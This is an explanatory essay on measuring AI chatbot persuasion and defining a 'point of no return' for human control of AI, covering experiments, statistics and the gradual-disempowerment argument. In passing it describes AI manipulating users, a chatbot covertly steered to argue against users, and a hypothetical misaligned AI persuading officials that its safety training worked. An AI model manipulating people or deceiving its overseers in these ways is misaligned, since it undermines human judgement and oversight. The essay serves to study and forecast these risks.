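# Measuring AI Persuasion and Forecasting Whether It Could Cause a Point of No Return

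## The forecasting question and the basic measurements

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do through communication. Most research on it concerns text conversations between a person and a chatbot, where the results are strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Forecasters, by contrast, ask how likely such systems are to cause lasting change in a society, and in particular whether persuasion could bring about a point of no return, after which people can no longer significantly alter the course of AI development.

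Nobody can calculate the probability of a point of no return directly from the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues call the consequences "challenging" to predict because they depend on who gets the most persuasive systems, whom those people target, and what safeguards or other frictions limit them. There is also disagreement about how persuasive AI is now. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts the experimental results but reports no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader, and gives more weight to the scarcity of visible real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch's assessment differs from the experimental results partly because it counts relationship-building, mass campaigns and the invention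 of new ideologies as persuasion, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes after text chats with a median length of 14 minutes. A system could easily excel at such chats and be mediocre at the other forms of persuasion.

The chatbots in these studies run on language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make them by training, which Karnofsky (2021) describes in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as trial and error on a massive scale, in which a model makes a guess, receives the right answer, and improves over millions of repetitions. A language model guesses the next fragment of a passage of text. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. A "persuasive AI" in an experiment is often just a commercial assistant with a written instruction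 to change its partner's mind.

Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions has a good deal of power over what users hear. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate a common fear that a company could steer the beliefs of millions of users, and points out that a subtler attempt might go unnoticed.

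### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also treats it as a subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the other person free to scrutinise them. A chatbot that tells a voter what a new tram line would cost and who would ride it is persuading rationally. If it invents a fatal accident, or plays on the voter's fears so that she stops weighing the costs, it is manipulating her. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it removes people's options instead of changing their minds.

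Some sources use these words differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which makes manipulation its opposite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and says that harmful manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate influence.

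Measures of opinion change include persuasion of every kind, so estimating the portion due to manipulation requires separate evidence. Akbulut and colleagues recorded how far 10,101 participants changed their beliefs or behaviour, but they called the outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a change of mind might come from honest argument, manipulation or both. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Forecasters also cannot simply ask participants whether they were manipulated. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues collected, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) with the persuadee's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

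### Where the question came from

The worry about lasting social damage predates capable chatbots. On 20 November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted an essay on LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) described six kinds of tool. Analysers extend the focus groups and message tests that campaigns already run. Feeders are the recommendation and search algorithms that determine what people read. Chatbots could first be trained to keep users engaged and later retrained to persuade them. Coaches read the history of a conversation and advise a human persuader on what to say next. Kokotajlo also imagined drugs that make people more suggestible, and an "Imperius Curse", an input crafted to make its target agree to a request or adopt a belief. He presumed that the curse would fail on humans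 but might work on AI systems, since an attacker could steal a copy of one and experiment on it until something worked.

Kokotajlo expected such tools to improve before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, mainly because they depend on the same data and techniques as the rest of AI. Better language models make better chatbots and coaches. They also make it easy to measure subtle traits such as a person's ideology, and once developers can measure an outcome, they can train a system to produce it. A human propagandist learns slowly and from noisy signals, whereas a system with access to millions of conversations could discover which sequence of moves works on which kind of person, including strategies too intricate for anyone to refine by hand. None of this requires general intelligence. Kokotajlo also raised the possibility of an "overhang",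 in which cost, risk and ethical qualms may have kept people from building the strongest tools, so that a fall in cost and risk could set off a rush to build them.

These arguments about mechanism have held up better than Kokotajlo's historical ones. He noted that some people blame the printing press for Europe's religious wars and say radio helped totalitarian movements, and he had the impression that collective reasoning had worsened over the previous decade or so. He offered no measurement of that decline, so it is hard to say whether the internet, which also brought search engines and Wikipedia, had any net effect on collective reasoning.

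Kokotajlo labelled *Persuasion Tools* speculation. He quoted a scenario in which "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane" but thought it unlikely. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and slowly, defences to improve as well, and societies to become somewhat, but not massively, worse at reasoning together. He did not rule out more extreme outcomes, and he gave 5% credence to persuasion tools mattering more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Even the modest deterioration worried him, because a society slightly worse at solving problems in general would also be worse at noticing and solving the problems of AI. It could pass the point where action still helps well before any AI system took control of anything.

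"Gradual" and "not massive" are hard to check because they have no unit. The same problem came up in the comments under a November 2021 post on when AI might transform the world by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky doubted that persuasion was a serious route to a point of no return. On 31 March 2022 he told Kokotajlo that Kokotajlo's short story about the next five years lacked "a kind of quantification", and that it mattered a great deal how effective the widespread targeting of persuasion in the story was meant to be. He also wanted to see how large an effect people get from existing techniques such as focus groups and A/B tests, which show different people different versions of a message. Kokotajlo agreed. "Currently I don't have good metrics to forecast on, much less good forecasts", he replied on 21 April 2022, referring both to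 persuasion and to AI-induced points of no return. He added that he was working on the problem.

Researchers have since closed part of that gap. They can now measure how much one conversation changes an opinion, with a stated margin of error, but they have no comparable measure of changes in a society's ability to correct itself.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

Suppose a city proposes to charge cars for entering the centre, and 2,000 residents join a study. A computer randomly assigns 1,000 of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge (the treated group) and the other 1,000 to chat with a bot about gardening (the control group). Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement with the charge from 0 to 100. The control group averages 47 and the treated group 55. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two averages, 8 percentage points on the opinion scale.

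The researchers can credit the argument with those 8 points because they assigned participants to the two groups at random. Apart from chance differences, the groups start out alike in age, politics and prior opinion, and any news that breaks during the study reaches both. The control group chats about gardening so that both groups have the experience of talking to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues used this design, with a chat about a neutral topic as the control. They also asked for opinions before the conversation and adjusted for the answers, which makes the estimate more precise.

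Luck still leaves some uncertainty, and its size depends on how widely opinions vary. The usual measure of that variation is the standard deviation (SD). Let it be 25 points in each group, which for a bell-shaped spread of opinion means that about two-thirds of people fall within 25 points of their group's average. The standard error, the typical amount by which chance throws off the estimated effect, is then

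√(25²/1000 + 25²/1000) ≈ 1.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 5.8 to 10.2. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. With only 100 people in each group, the interval would run from about 1 to 15, making it hard to distinguish a trivial effect from a huge one. The interval accounts only for chance, not for bias from using paid volunteers who differ from the rest of the city.

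Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation. Here that gives 8/25, or 0.32 SD. The result depends on how much people's opinions vary, so in a group with a standard deviation of 15, the same 8-point shift would count as 0.53 SD.

Political decisions are often yes or no. If every rating above 50 counts as a yes, and the ratings again have a bell-shaped spread, support is 45% in the control group and 58% in the treated group. This rise of 13 percentage points means that 13 more people in every hundred say yes, which turns a minority into a majority. But the gain depends on where opinion starts. If the control group had averaged 20 and the treated group 28, the same 8-point effect would have raised support from 12% to 19%, and the charge would still have lost heavily. An average also doesn't show whose opinion moved. An 8-point effect could be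 a small shift in everyone or an 80-point shift in one person out of ten.

Velez and colleagues report real effects in all three forms. They studied persuasion about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. One group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their existing view. Another group spent eight weeks with an everyday assistant that was secretly instructed to argue against their view whenever the topic came up naturally.

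| | Invented city study | One open conversation, Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the original scale | 8 points (0–100 scale) | 0.49 points (five-point scale) | 0.05 points (five-point scale) |
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| Change on a yes-or-no question | 13 pp | 21 pp | 1 pp |

The 21 points (95% interval 17 to 25) look surprisingly large beside 0.36 SD. They come from a single question about a payment of $1,500 a month, while the other two figures average three questions. The researchers also counted neutral answers as votes against, so a supporter who moved to neutral after hearing the case against the payment counted as a lost vote. The 21 points measure movement towards whichever side the chatbot argued. It argued against the payment with supporters and for it with opponents, so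 much of that movement would cancel out in a real ballot.

The covert figures average over everyone who had the altered assistant, including the 40% who never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. A small figure can therefore mean that the arguments were weak or that few people heard them.

### From one conversation to a probability

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate the two using a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message, so they measure only acceptance. How long the effect lasts also matters. Suppose a quarter of the 8-point effect in the invented city survives for six months, and one resident in ten ever has such a conversation. The average shift across the city at six months is then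 8 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.2 points. A new model that doubled the initial effect would raise the average shift to 0.4 points, if nothing else changed.

The multiplication is crude. It leaves out rival chatbots arguing the other way and residents who convince their neighbours. It would also give a badly wrong estimate for a campaign aimed at the twelve members of the city council. An average shift of 0.2 points might decide a very close vote, but it is almost no help in judging whether the city could later recognise the charge as a mistake and repeal it. By this stage, sampling error in the first experiment is one of the smaller sources of uncertainty. A forecast has to carry the uncertainty from every step through to the final probability, including the effect of a conversation, how long that effect lasts, the public's exposure, the trend as models improve, and the social consequence.

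## Defining a point of no return precisely enough to forecast it

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), which Kokotajlo published a few weeks before *Persuasion Tools*, defines the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". An AI takeover in the ordinary sense, with machines ordering people about and monopolising violence, might not follow until years later. Kokotajlo had career advice in mind. Someone who expects a takeover in fifteen years may think they have time for ten years of training, but the training will come too late if the chance to reduce the risk disappears after eight.

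Kokotajlo credited the philosopher Toby Ord with essentially the same idea. Discussing risks to humanity's whole future, Ord had recommended focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the date of the catastrophe. His example was climate change, where the effects lag so far behind the causes that it may be too late to prevent them by the time they appear.

In one of the essay's three examples, a developer has confined a superhuman AI system, but nobody knows how to make such systems pursue the right goals, and rivals will soon release their own before anyone can convince them not to. In another, much weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, even though safety research is falling behind.

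In the remaining example, AI is not yet very capable at anything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have destroyed collective reasoning "in the relevant places". Everything has become so tribal that AI projects and governments will not take the risk seriously. Powerful ideological factions dominate their attention because those factions have more money and data than the people worried about AI, and therefore better persuasion tools. Kokotajlo also suggested a variant in which the safety community itself falls apart or gets worse at finding the truth.

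The events that matter in this story happen in AI projects and governments, so average public opinion is a poor guide to it. The factions win because their tools are better than their opponents', and measuring the best chatbot's effect cannot show how unequal access is. In the variant, the people who have lost their judgement are the ones who would have to notice the loss.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) adds some narrower routes. An AI system with bad goals might only have to convince the people in power that its safety training had worked and that anyone asking for more safeguards was paranoid. Many respected humans would presumably be saying so already, and the system could support them. Alternatively, a company that dismisses the risk could use its latest AI to win the argument. Neither route requires a large change in public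 opinion, and either could succeed before AI had any visible effect on economic growth. The essay also softens Kokotajlo's definition to the loss of "most of our ability" to reduce the risk, probably over an extended period.

### The falling ball

In LessWrong's review of 2020 posts, Zack M. Davis agreed with Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* that the time to prevent an outcome comes before the outcome, but objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a fact about the world. Davis argued that it exists only relative to a class of interventions.

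Davis illustrated this with a 1 kg ball falling from rest, which gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. The last moment someone can stop it depends on their net. If the net can absorb a momentum (mass times speed) of X kg·m/s, the ball becomes unstoppable after X/9.8 seconds. A net rated at 19.6 kg·m/s has to catch the ball within 2 seconds, and one rated at 49 within 5. (Davis stated the limit in units of force, but the calculation works only for momentum.) It therefore makes no sense to calculate the deadline first and use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

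Davis also doubted that influence over something as complicated as AI would run out at any identifiable point. Humanity lost some of that influence when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not devote himself to alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A pessimist about alignment should think that most of the loss has already happened. A future historian could date a takeover, but the date of the point of no return would depend on which alternative histories the historian compared.

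Kokotajlo replied that he agreed about the ball and had not meant otherwise. His essay had tied the point of no return to a "we", a group or even one person with some influence to lose. It had also mentioned that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago, although Davis thought it treated this as an afterthought. As for Wiener and the Greeks, Kokotajlo said he measured the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when they have lost most of that, however much they had five years ago.

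That reply deals with the ancient Greeks, but "now" needs a fixed date. Suppose a group loses 30% of its remaining influence every year, and the point of no return is the loss of 80%. Measured from the start of 2027, it arrives after about four and a half years, in the middle of 2031. If the group resets its baseline every January, the point of no return is always four and a half years away, however little influence is left. Davis is also right that nothing special happens in the middle of 2031. The group loses 30% a year both before and after that date, and somebody chose 80% as the threshold. The threshold can still be useful for planning, as long as nobody assumes that the decline suddenly steepens there.

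### A definition that forecasters can use

Both sides of this exchange can accept a definition that states its assumptions. A group's influence at a given time can be defined as the most that it could do to make a bad outcome less likely:

influence = P(outcome if the group does nothing new) − P(outcome if the group takes its best available action),

where P stands for probability. The point of no return is the first date on which the group has lost a stated fraction of the influence it had on a baseline date, provided that it does not recover within a stated period. To apply this, a forecaster has to name the group, the actions open to it, the outcome, the fraction and the period.

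The list of available actions should include only what the group knows how to do and could actually carry out. Another commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* observed that if anything physically possible counts, there is basically never a point of no return, because somebody "could" always type out the code of a friendly superintelligence.

The forecast that "AI persuasion will make it impossible for the country to control AI" is vague. A more precise version, for an invented country, could define the bad outcome as three more years without a law that lets a regulator block the release of an unsafe AI system. The three years would start on the date the forecaster is considering. A fixed deadline, such as the end of 2035, would distort the measure, because in December 2035 nobody would have time to pass a law and every group's influence would fall to nothing, with or without persuasion.

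The following example and the probabilities in the table are invented. A small charity can publish research and brief members of parliament, while the prime minister can introduce a bill and threaten to resign if it fails. By 2029, a well-funded faction's chatbots have made opposition to the law a test of party loyalty, and the committee chairs who used to meet the charity no longer do. By 2032, the faction has won over most of the prime minister's own party, which would replace its leader rather than pass the bill.

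| Chance of three more years without the law | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If neither the charity nor the prime minister does anything new | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| If the charity runs its best campaign | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| If the prime minister makes the strongest possible effort | 10% | 35% | 90% |

The charity could lower the risk by 10 percentage points in 2027 but by only 1 in 2029, so it has lost 90% of its influence. Over the same period, the prime minister's influence falls from 60 points to 50, a loss of 17%. By 2032 it is down to 5 points, a loss of 92% from 2027. If the threshold is an 80% loss of influence, the same campaign puts the charity past its point of no return by January 2029 and the prime minister by January 2032, assuming that neither recovers.

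A precise version of the original forecast would be: "By January 2032, the prime minister will have lost at least 80% of the influence held in January 2027 over whether the country gets this law within three years, and will not regain it in the following two years." This version still doesn't specify the cause of the loss. Kokotajlo later added a note to his essay distinguishing points of no return that AI brings about from those due to nuclear war, pandemics and other events. Forecasts about persuasion need a similar distinction. If the charity had lost its access because of an embezzlement scandal, it would still have lost influence, but not because of AI persuasion. To attribute the loss to persuasion, a forecaster has to estimate how much influence the charity would have kept without the chatbots.

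### Costly to reverse, or irreversible

Suppose the governing party loses an election in 2030 and the new committee chairs start taking the charity's calls again. Its influence returns to 8 points. The 2029 setback was harmful and may have left the country without a safety law for several years, but it was not a point of no return. Political will can recover, so a forecast should not count every period of polarisation or official indifference as permanent.

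The period in the definition helps with this but delays confirmation. With a two-year period, nobody could confirm a January 2029 loss until January 2031. Even then, "irreversible" would only mean that the charity had not recovered in two years. A longer period gives better evidence that the loss is permanent, but the confirmation comes too late to be much use in preventing it.

Kokotajlo's historical example in *Against GDP* shows how easy it is to confuse a change that is difficult to reverse with one that is impossible to reverse. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, although world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo thought that non-Western societies had already passed the point of no return. There "wasn't much" they could do, he wrote, but he added in brackets that change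 would at least have been "a lot harder" in 1700 than in 1000 or 1500, which only implies that reversal was difficult. Whether the loss was reversible also depends on which outcome is meant. Indonesia and the Philippines became independent in the twentieth century, so foreign rule there was reversible over a few centuries, but the spread of European languages and religions across the Americas largely wasn't. Kokotajlo could also see where the process was heading because he knew how it had turned out, which somebody living in 1700 did not.

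Even after waiting, forecasters could not observe influence directly, because it is a difference between two possible futures and only one of them happens. If the charity never runs its best campaign in 2029, nobody observes what the campaign would have achieved. If it runs the campaign and fails, it may have been unlucky or badly organised. Forecasters therefore have to rely on proxies, such as whether officials still change course when someone shows them a documented mistake.

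### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest argument that people could permanently lose control without any decisive event. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, though imperfectly. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks cannot ignore them all indefinitely. The paper compares a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less reason to listen to its citizens because it does not need their taxes.

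If AI replaces people in these roles, the dependence weakens and deliberate steering gets harder. This can happen without any AI system planning it. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, states because their rivals do, and individuals because an AI companion is patient and always available. People might grow richer while this happens. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth and comforts but have less and less say in where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs.

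Persuasion would contribute to a point of no return mainly through culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could keep a harmful ideology going without healthy human communities. They could also find messages that exploit human biases before societies learn to resist them. A company could then use its economic power to shape public opinion, and use that support to win policies that increase its economic power.

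These systems can check one another, as when governments regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a check can just move the problem from one system to another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost their job, people keep their incomes but now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

The claim that the loss would be "effectively irreversible" rests on this kind of feedback, because people need influence in order to win influence back. In a toy model, human influence is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Every year, competition removes 16 points, while people win back 20% of the influence they held at the start of the year. At 80 points, the losses and gains are equal. A society that starts at 81 slowly recovers, while one that starts at 79 loses only 0.2 points in the first year, which no survey would detect. After ten years the declining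 society still has 74 points, but after twenty it has 42, and within another five it has none.

At the start, an outside boost of slightly more than 1 point would have turned the decline into a recovery. After ten years, it would take more than 6 points, and after twenty, more than 38. Reformers who can contribute 10 points at once can still rescue the society in year 12 but not in year 13, and those who can contribute 30 have until year 18. As with Davis's nets, the deadline depends on strength, and no conspicuous event marks it in year 12 or year 18.

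The threshold exists only because the model makes recovery depend on the influence people still have. If courts and constitutions restored 15.8 points every year regardless, the society at 79 would lose a fifth of a point a year and still have about 75 points after twenty years. Whether recovery in real institutions is closer to depending on people's remaining influence or to staying fixed is an empirical question. Kulveit and colleagues published a version of their argument as a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, and they support it with historical parallels and reasoning about incentives, not with a measured rate of decline. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists the location of any tipping points as an open research question. It also warns that the kinds of harm may be hard to recognise in advance, although Kulveit and colleagues believe intervention is still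 possible.

Gradual disempowerment also makes it harder to say what persuasion caused. Job losses, military competition and persuasive AI could each remove a few points without any one of them being enough to push the society below 80. A forecaster who asks whether persuasion alone will cause a point of no return may then answer "no", even if the society would have stayed above 80 without persuasion.

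## Measuring how far one conversation moves opinion

Researchers have measured the persuasive effect of a single conversation better than any other quantity in a forecast about AI persuasion, but the result depends heavily on how they set up the experiment. The same method can give an effect of 2 or 3 points on one political question and more than 10 on another.

### Designing the experiment

Researchers first choose the issues. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten British policy proposals and let the elite debaters in the study vote on which positions they expected to argue most persuasively. The AI and all the other human persuaders then argued for the same positions. Letting the debaters choose gave them a fair chance against the AI, but it probably made every persuader look more effective than they would have on randomly chosen political questions.

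Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, chose 60 issues because an earlier experiment had found relatively strong persuasion on them. Participants' support rose by 12.6 points on a 0–100 scale. Since people were persuadable on these issues, a forecaster who applied that figure to a question most voters settled years ago would overestimate the effect. Velez and colleagues likewise chose basic income partly because it was not a prominent issue.

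Participants next rate their agreement with the proposal. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three ratings on a 0–100 scale, which smooths out careless answers but also changes the effect size in standard deviations. If each rating has a standard deviation of 30 points and any two correlate at 0.75, the average has a standard deviation of 30 × √((1 + 2 × 0.75)/3), or about 27 points. An 8-point effect then rises from 0.27 to 0.29 SD, even though opinion has moved by the same number of points.

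Adjusting for a person's first rating can make the estimated effect of a conversation more precise. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment cuts the standard error to √(1 − 0.8²), or 60% of its original size. Without it, researchers would need nearly three times as many participants for the same precision. Hackenburg and colleagues made this adjustment by fitting a statistical model in which the second rating depends on the first rating, the issue, the number of conversations the person has already had, and the kind of partner.

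The effect also depends on people's starting opinions. Somebody who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can move up only 10 points. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Familiarity with the topic mattered less, with a lead of 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Suppose the chatbot in the invented city study moves opponents of the charge by 12 points and supporters by 4. A study with equal numbers of each would find an average effect of 8 points, but one that recruited only opponents would find 12.

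Some experiments choose which side the AI argues so that each participant's rating has room to move toward it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), the AI argued for a statement if the participant first rated it 50 or lower and against it otherwise.

A computer then assigns each participant to a partner at random. People can still leave before the second rating, and if they leave one kind of partner more often than another, the groups stop being comparable. In each of Hackenburg and colleagues' three studies of attitudes, between 4% and 5% of persuadees dropped out. In the first two, fewer people left the AI and control conversations than the human ones. The researchers therefore recalculated AI's lead under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, and the lead remained above zero.

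The conversations lasted 2 to 10 turns, each consisting of one message from the persuadee and one reply. Afterwards, persuadees answered the three original questions again. The control group did the same after a neutral chat. A control group is needed because ratings drift even when nobody argues. Someone who clicks 20 when their real view is closer to 30 will tend to click a higher number next time. If the persuader always argues against the first answer, this drift looks like persuasion. Moore and colleagues measured the drift by having a control group rate a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" before and after a conversation about whether dogs are better than cats.

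Rauchfleisch and Jungherr wanted to compare different warnings about a chatbot, so all their participants, including the "control" group, talked to the persuasive chatbot. Their 12.6 points are therefore a before-and-after change. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar figure for AI, roughly 13 points, but theirs is the difference from a neutral conversation.

### Pleasing the researcher, and who takes part

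Participants may also guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment offers some evidence on this. One group saw a prominent label identifying their partner as AI, and their opinions moved by 13.1 points, about as much as without the label. The label added little information, since 98–99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Another group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its aim, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

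People who were eager to please should have moved further once they knew what the chatbot wanted. The result counts against the simplest kind of demand effect, but participants who read the instructions may have felt they were supposed to show they could resist. Hackenburg and colleagues have better evidence. In a follow-up months later, they still detected part of AI's effect, and by then few people would have remembered which answer was expected.

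Both experiments recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour and excluded anyone who failed a check that they were engaging with the conversation. Many of the people being persuaded took part several times, but AI's lead also appeared in their first sessions. That lead was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined. The estimates apply only to people willing to read and reply for a quarter of an hour, because no subgroup included people who would have closed the chat window.

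### AI against human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies of political attitudes between October 2025 and May 2026, using commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They instructed every model to persuade by providing information, which earlier research had found to work best. The AI moved opinions further than the neutral conversation did, by about 13 points. The table compares the AI with each group of human persuaders, with 95% intervals in brackets.

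| Human persuaders | How many | Preparation | Their effect (points, 0–100 scale) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of research and 7 of practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
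| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Study 1 covered the first three groups. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people had 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best persuaders in each of these two groups won up to £1,000, and everyone in both groups earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more effective they were relative to the AI. In Study 3, the canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, though probably few of those resembled a typed debate about government policy with an anonymous stranger.

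In Study 2, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing. In a joint analysis of both studies, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The table puts the original lead at 4.6 points, so the choice of statistical model changed that figure by 1.4 points, more than the 1.0-point improvement after coaching.

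No individual did better than the AI either. The researchers made 318 estimates of individual persuaders, counting the coached debaters twice, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. These estimates are less informative than they look, because a debater in Study 1 had only about 18 conversations. If persuadees' adjusted ratings vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, chance alone typically shifts a debater's average by about 15/√18, or 3.5 points. The researchers' model therefore pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which makes outliers rare.

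They also repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI. There is no sign that anyone was much better than the AI, though someone slightly better could easily have gone undetected.

### Why speed and length matter

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and began replying in under a second. Study 2 included an AI that had to write at roughly human length and wait about 92 seconds before replying. This AI performed no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The people being persuaded talked with the slower AI for as long as with the fast one, so the fast AI's advantage did not come from keeping people talking.

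The limits reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The people it was trying to persuade rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6 or 7 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

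This evidence suggests that AI beat the experts largely by providing more information. It does not establish that making more claims causes more persuasion, because the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own. They also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages at the same time, so the effects of those two changes cannot be separated. And the number of claims can correlate closely with persuasion across 13 group averages but still be a poor predictor of persuasion in any one conversation.

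The coached debaters' result is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they made only about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 and only tied with them. If each doubling of the number of claims added as much as it seems to have added between the slow and fast AI, the slow AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or perhaps waiting a minute and a half for a machine's reply put people off. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that human persuaders did better by playing down facts. Conversations in which persuaders reported relying more on stories, the persuadee's values or open questions were no more persuasive than information-led ones.

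If AI's advantage depends on volume, it should be smaller where the medium limits how much anybody can communicate, as speech does. Moore and colleagues found that AI could persuade people in a spoken conversation, but only 24 people took part in that condition, and it included no human persuaders for comparison. The advantage could also shrink if human persuaders had better tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a folder of prepared answers could send far more information.

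### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) reported no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies, giving more weight to precise ones. This one included 12 comparisons from 7 studies, with 17,422 participants in all. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

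Hackenburg and colleagues' Study 1 and the meta-analysis still disagree when their results are converted to the same scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results imply a standard deviation (SD) of about 27 points on a similar British opinion scale. Using that figure, AI's lead in Study 1 was about 0.17 SD over elite debaters and about 0.30 SD over random laypeople. Both are well outside the meta-analysis's interval.

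The studies tested different things, though. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models they covered, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are all older than those that faced the debaters. In 7 of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation, and in 5 of those the message was under 200 words. A short message prevents AI from using its speed and volume, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they slowed it down. Hackenburg and colleagues' result would therefore lead one to expect a tie.

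The topics and outcomes varied too. They included vaccination, propaganda and quiz questions, and some participants rated how effective a message seemed instead of reporting their own opinions. The human competitors also differed. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues, whose work on persuasion risks supplied nearly half of the participants, compared a chatbot conversation of up to 500 seconds with a video of a person speaking for 30 to 60 seconds.

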